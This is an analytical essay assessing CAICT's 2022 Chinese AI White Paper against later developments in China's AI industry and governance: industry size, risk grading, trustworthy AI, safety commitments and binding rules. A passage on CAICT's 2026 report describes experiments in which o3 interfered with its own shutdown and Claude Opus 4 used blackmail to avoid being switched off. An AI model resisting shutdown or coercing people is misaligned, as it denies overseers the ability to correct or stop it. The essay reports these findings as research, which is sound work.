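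Officials have not agreed on the date or the growth rate either. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that the National Bureau of Statistics expected the industry to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, growing by nearly 30 percent. That would put 2025 at about 920 billion yuan, well below the figure MIIT's minister gave three weeks later. In December 2026, an MIIT official still put the industry at 1.2 trillion yuan without giving a year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

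CAICT's estimate for 2025 is internally consistent. Xinhua reports CAICT's shares and growth rates for three segments of the industry, and working backward from each gives the same 2024 total, 857 billion yuan. Any break in the series is therefore more likely between 2023 and 2024.

CAICT has since led the drafting of two standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies. SESEC, a European standards project in China, reported in *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* that officials had approved them by April 2026. Common rules should make future figures easier to compare, but someone would have to recalculate the older series to fix it. CAICT would also still be defining and measuring an industry that its own ministry promotes.

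Even so, the industry probably met the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan. The rival institute's narrower forecast implies about 480 billion yuan for that year. CAICT was right to expect growth, but the claim that the industry doubled in the two years after 2023 is much less certain.

### Companies, clusters and "+AI"

China produced many strong AI companies, as CAICT had expected. According to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), the United States has three leading developers, while China has a changing group of dozens. Two of the best known, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were founded in 2023, so CAICT could not have named them in the 2022 white paper.

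The forecast of clusters was easier to make. Xinhua reports that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong now account for more than 80 percent of the industry. Six of the eight areas that MIIT had selected by early 2021 were in those five places. The ministry may have helped these regions, but they were already strong when it chose them.

CAICT predicted a shift from "AI+," in which AI companies look for uses for their technology in other industries, to "+AI," in which established companies add AI to their existing work, starting from their own problems and data. It thought that these established companies might come to lead the process, and that the most advanced would sell their solutions to others in the same field.

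A materials factory in Zhejiang, described by Xinhua, shows how hard the two are to separate. An inspector there used to check nearly 3,000 silk spindles a day for breaks and stains. Twenty cameras now do the checking, taking 2.5 seconds per spindle, and the inspector labels photographs of stained ones. The factory had the problem, the data and the expertise, but a technician at Baidu, an AI supplier, explained how the system works.

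In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, launched "AI Plus," a national program to promote the use of AI across the economy. CAICT had expected the "AI Plus" form to give way, but the program's aim was close to what CAICT meant by "+AI." Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* compares the program with the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, in which AI was only the 11th item. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025) reports that nearly a decade of local experiments preceded the national policy. The government has also pressed established companies to take the lead. China Daily reports that in February 2026, the agency that oversees China's central state-owned enterprises told them to organize the development of AI in their industries and find uses suited to their main business.

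MIIT's minister told Xinhua that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The minister did not define adoption, which could range from using an office chatbot to automating a production line. The ministry again reported "more than 30 percent" in December 2026, so the published figures show no measurable progress over the year. Experts cited by Hope considered many current uses superficial.

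Applications contributed only about a third of the AI industry's growth in 2025, although they made up 55 percent of the industry, according to CAICT estimates reported by Xinhua. They grew by 22 percent, while basic infrastructure grew by 59 percent and contributed about half of the total increase. Established industries are using more AI, as CAICT expected, but there is little evidence yet that they lead its development.

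## The governance it proposed and what China adopted

CAICT welcomed the spread of AI into established industries as a source of growth, but thought this spread also made AI risky. It therefore put more weight on how applications conflict with law, ethics and social order than on technical faults alone, and sorted the risks into three kinds.

### The risks it listed

The white paper puts technical flaws first. Attackers can fool deep-learning models, outsiders cannot see how the models reach a decision, and biased training data leads to unfair results. CAICT's examples include glasses printed with a pattern that confuses face recognition. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a presentation by a CAICT researcher, mentions a reported case in which such glasses unlocked 19 phones.

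The second kind is strain on existing law. In July 2021 an Australian court ruled that a patent application could name an AI system as the inventor. American and British authorities had refused to accept this. CAICT cites the ruling as a sign of how unsettled the law had become. An appeal court overturned the ruling on April 13, 2022, the day after the white paper came out.

The third is harm to ethics and social order. CAICT's clearest example is Xsolla, a Russian online payments company. In 2021, Xsolla used an algorithm to judge which employees were "not engaged" and unproductive, and dismissed 147 people, a third of its staff by CAICT's count.

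The 2022 Artificial Intelligence White Paper does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system. CAICT had come closer to the subject in its 2021 paper on trustworthy AI, which, according to CSET's summary, recommended a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence. The 2022 paper drops that advice without explanation.

### From principles to rules

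CAICT divided governance into soft law, such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and company codes, and hard law, meaning binding legislation and regulation. In its account, soft law dominated from 2017, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced a well-known set of AI principles. It dated the turn toward hard law to the European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021. CAICT expected hard law to back up soft law but not replace it.

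CAICT also expected governments to write rules for particular uses, because the same technique can have very different consequences in different settings. Germany issued an ethics code for automated driving in 2017 and passed legislation in 2021. Medical regulators concentrated on which AI devices could go on sale. China regulated face recognition through its new privacy law and a judicial interpretation from its highest court, while some American states and cities barred government agencies from using the technology in public places. CAICT lists China's rules on data collected by cars as a draft from May 2021, although the final version had been in force since October of that year.

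CAICT rightly portrays the EU as moving steadily from ethics to regulation and hoping to set the world's rules. The AI Act became law in 2024 with four levels of risk, which DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Putting it into practice has been harder. CAICT's later report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), describes a European Commission proposal to lighten the Act's requirements and make its deadlines depend on whether technical standards are ready, with full application as late as 2028.

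In the white paper, CAICT correctly described the United States as cautious about regulation but gave too much weight to bills. It cited three, on algorithmic accountability, biometric privacy and the transparency of online platforms, none of which became law. Federal policy then moved further from regulation. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of earlier AI policies, and that July the White House published an action plan with more than 90 recommendations to speed up innovation. Some states did regulate, and by the end of 2025, as CAICT notes in its 2026 report, California and New York had both enacted laws on the most advanced models.

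In *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary from September, Zhou (2026) argues that Washington has since been giving up its laissez-faire approach. Zhou's examples include talks about having leading AI companies put roughly 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. That would be a large intervention in ownership, but it would not by itself set safety rules for any product.

CAICT said that China was pursuing soft and hard law together. In 2022 China had national ethical norms and three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but no general law on AI. This is still broadly true, although China now has far more of both kinds of law. An MIIT vice minister said in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) that by August 2026 the country had nearly 200 key AI standards and was organizing ethics reviews in several cities.

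### The security framework and the nine-cell grid

The white paper makes two proposals of its own for controlling risk. The first is a security framework taken from a report CAICT published in December 2020. Under it, a company sets security goals, works out what capabilities it needs to meet them, and then chooses the technology and management to provide those capabilities.

Under the framework, a bank that lets customers log in with their faces might start with the goal of keeping impostors out. It would then need the capability to detect manipulated images, which calls for technology such as tests with deliberately deceptive pictures. It would also need management, with someone responsible for the problem and for deciding when to switch the system off. Starting with the goal is sensible because it discourages companies from buying security tools before they know what they are protecting.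 But the framework would suit almost any software, and the white paper does not specify how much security is enough.

CAICT proposed classifying and grading AI systems. It argued that existing laws and policies either required grading without explaining how to do it or only listed examples of risky systems, and so could not handle new applications. Its scheme classifies systems by autonomy, as those that assist people, human-machine hybrids or fully autonomous systems. It then grades them by importance and potential harm, as medium-low, high or ultra-high risk. Each class has all three grades, which makes nine categories.

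A program that marks possible tumors on a scan for a radiologist to check belongs in the assisting class. A missed tumor can kill, which suggests a high risk grade. But the radiologist also reads the scan, so a hospital could argue for medium-low. CAICT does not say whether human checking affects only the class or also lowers the grade.

CAICT's proposal shares a real weakness that CAICT had found in other schemes. It fills a single paragraph and doesn't set thresholds, name an assessor or list the duties for each combination of autonomy and risk. An ultra-high-risk system could therefore face a ban, a license requirement or just more paperwork. The grades are also hard to assign. A driverless taxi looks fully autonomous and at least high-risk, but its operator might call it a hybrid if remote staff can guide it around an obstacle. It is also unclear whether the risk grade should reflect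 the worst crash one car could cause or the expected harm from a whole fleet.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced a more developed system in September 2025. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, released it as non-binding guidance. DLA Piper pointed out that version 1.0, from 2024, had sorted risks into categories without setting risk levels. The new version has five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

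The most useful addition is scale, because a fault shared by ten thousand driverless taxis across a country would do far more damage than one shared by ten in a suburb, though both fleets may run the same software. Under the framework, a system's intelligence also helps determine its risk level, while CAICT kept autonomy on a separate axis. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic," and notes that it leaves regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard.

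The similarities do not show that CAICT's grid shaped the framework, because risk grading was already a common idea in 2022. CAICT itself cited the EU's draft, a Canadian directive on automated decisions and a Chinese policy document on algorithms.

The grid has a more direct successor in finance, where CAICT's AI institute and a committee of China's internet finance association have studied how to use large models within the rules. CAICT's 2026 report describes a scheme that classifies systems by four levels of autonomy and by the risk of the task. The risk depends on factors such as whether the system involves customers' money or the institution's own, and whether it could disrupt the market. These factors are specific enough for a bank to assess a loan-approval model, which "importance" and "harm" alone were not.

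### Trustworthy AI as a bridge

Grading shows a company how careful it needs to be, but its engineers still have to know what to build. CAICT calls trustworthy AI a bridge between governance and industry practice, meaning a set of methods that turn principles into requirements for design, testing and operation. Wang gives the example of the principle that viewers have a right to know when a video is synthetic. The developer applies it by adding a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that lets regulators trace the video.

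The white paper concentrates on four properties of AI systems. One is robustness, which CAICT calls stability, meaning the ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Developers test it by giving a system inputs designed to cause errors, and by 2022 these tests had moved from digital images to physical objects such as road signs.

Explainability means people can understand a decision. CAICT describes several methods, all at an early stage. Researchers can display what happens inside a model, trace how particular training data affected it, or identify which features of an input mattered most. They can also build a simple model that imitates the complex one for a narrow range of cases, although the simple model may not reflect how the complex one works.

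For privacy, CAICT favors techniques that let organizations train a model together without sharing their raw data, an arrangement it calls "usable but not visible." It says fairness requires data that represents different groups properly, regular checks of that data, and algorithms that measure and reduce unequal treatment.

CAICT warns that work on one of these properties alone can undermine another, but gives no example. Privacy can conflict with fairness, for instance. A hospital can protect patients' privacy by adding random noise while training a model on their records, but the noise tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with few records, so the model may become less fair to them. To detect the problem, the hospital may also need to know patients' ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. CAICT wants an "optimal dynamic balance" but does not say who should decide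 what that is. The decision is a choice about values, and a certificate that combines all four properties can easily hide that choice.

### Tests and promises

CAICT's evidence that companies were already putting governance principles into practice came mainly from the AIIA. The alliance published a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and released its first assessments of trustworthiness in 2020, covering 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. CAICT calls the results an important reference for buyers, but it does not report what the tests measured or whether any system failed, so readers cannot tell how demanding the tests were. In *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), MacroPolo considered testing one of the most promising parts of CAICT's program but expected early evaluations to be crude.

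The alliance's promises became more detailed after generative AI became popular. In the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024), 17 companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limitations, and study the risks of new systems such as AI agents. The companies included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. By January 2026, 22 companies had made the commitments, according to CAICT's 2026 report, and 18 companies had disclosed a total of 43 practices, such as how they organize safety teams and test their models for weaknesses.

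The commitments can be read as real convergence with the rest of the world. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that they closely match those that leading developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. An expanded version of the commitments in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on the risks of the most advanced models. Companies that accept similar duties can at least compare their methods, and the published practices give outsiders something to check.

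But the constraint is weak. The AIIA's text sets no deadlines or penalties, and each company defines its own "realistic" baseline for risk. At Seoul, developers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below preset thresholds, a promise missing from the AIIA's text. AI Frontiers adds that DeepSeek was absent from the 2025 round and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The Chinese promises have probably spread good habits, but there is little sign that they have stopped a company from doing what it wanted.

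CAICT's testing has grown as well. It runs a safety benchmark with more than 30 organizations, using over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. A 2025 update covers content, defenses, applications, particular settings and frontier risks. CAICT says its tests found hallucination rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models, but it does not name the models in the report. It also acknowledges that the industry has no agreed safety tests, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare.

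The 2026 report covers AI systems that resist being shut down, a subject CAICT left out in 2022. In one experiment it describes, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 7 of 100 trials after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 percent of runs to avoid being switched off. Even so, CAICT's priorities for the short and medium term are labeling AI content, explaining decisions, better management and industry-specific tests. The report discusses AI that surpasses human intelligence only in a closing passage on the distant future.

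### Binding rules without a general law

China's hard law has developed mostly as CAICT expected, through rules for particular uses. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023, public generative AI services that August, face recognition in June 2025 and the labeling of AI-generated content in September 2025. The CAC has also drafted rules for AI companions. Companies register certain algorithms with the authorities and undergo safety assessments, and officials run periodic campaigns against abuses.

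CAICT was less successful at identifying which uses of AI would matter most. Apart from face recognition, the best-known rules concern services that shape what people read and watch, not cars or hospitals. The white paper hardly mentions content control, but Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns.

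Rulemaking also slowed. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not hurried to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence by updating the voluntary framework each year. However, Chinese officials can turn such guidance into binding standards quickly, as with the labeling standards, which took less than a year.

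A general AI law has taken much longer. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not send one to the legislature. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the country would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation. It also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China still had no unified national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) appeared the next day. Because the earlier plans did not lead to a draft reaching the legislature, the statement is good evidence that the government intends to pass a law but weaker evidence that it will do so soon.

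Official concern about losing control of AI has grown faster than the rules to prevent it. Version 1.0 of the safety framework already listed the risk that AI could become uncontrollable. Version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and its principles for trustworthy AI begin with people keeping the final say, which was not among CAICT's four properties in 2022. Less of this concern appears in more authoritative documents. An early draft of a technical document on generative AI mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons production as long-term risks, but the first draft of the resulting national standard did not. Still, Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

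On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

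The warning is one sentence in a long essay on international governance, which gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure, unequal access to AI and American export controls. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay calls for closer international coordination, not slower development, and criticizes countries for not recognizing one another's systems for grading AI risk.
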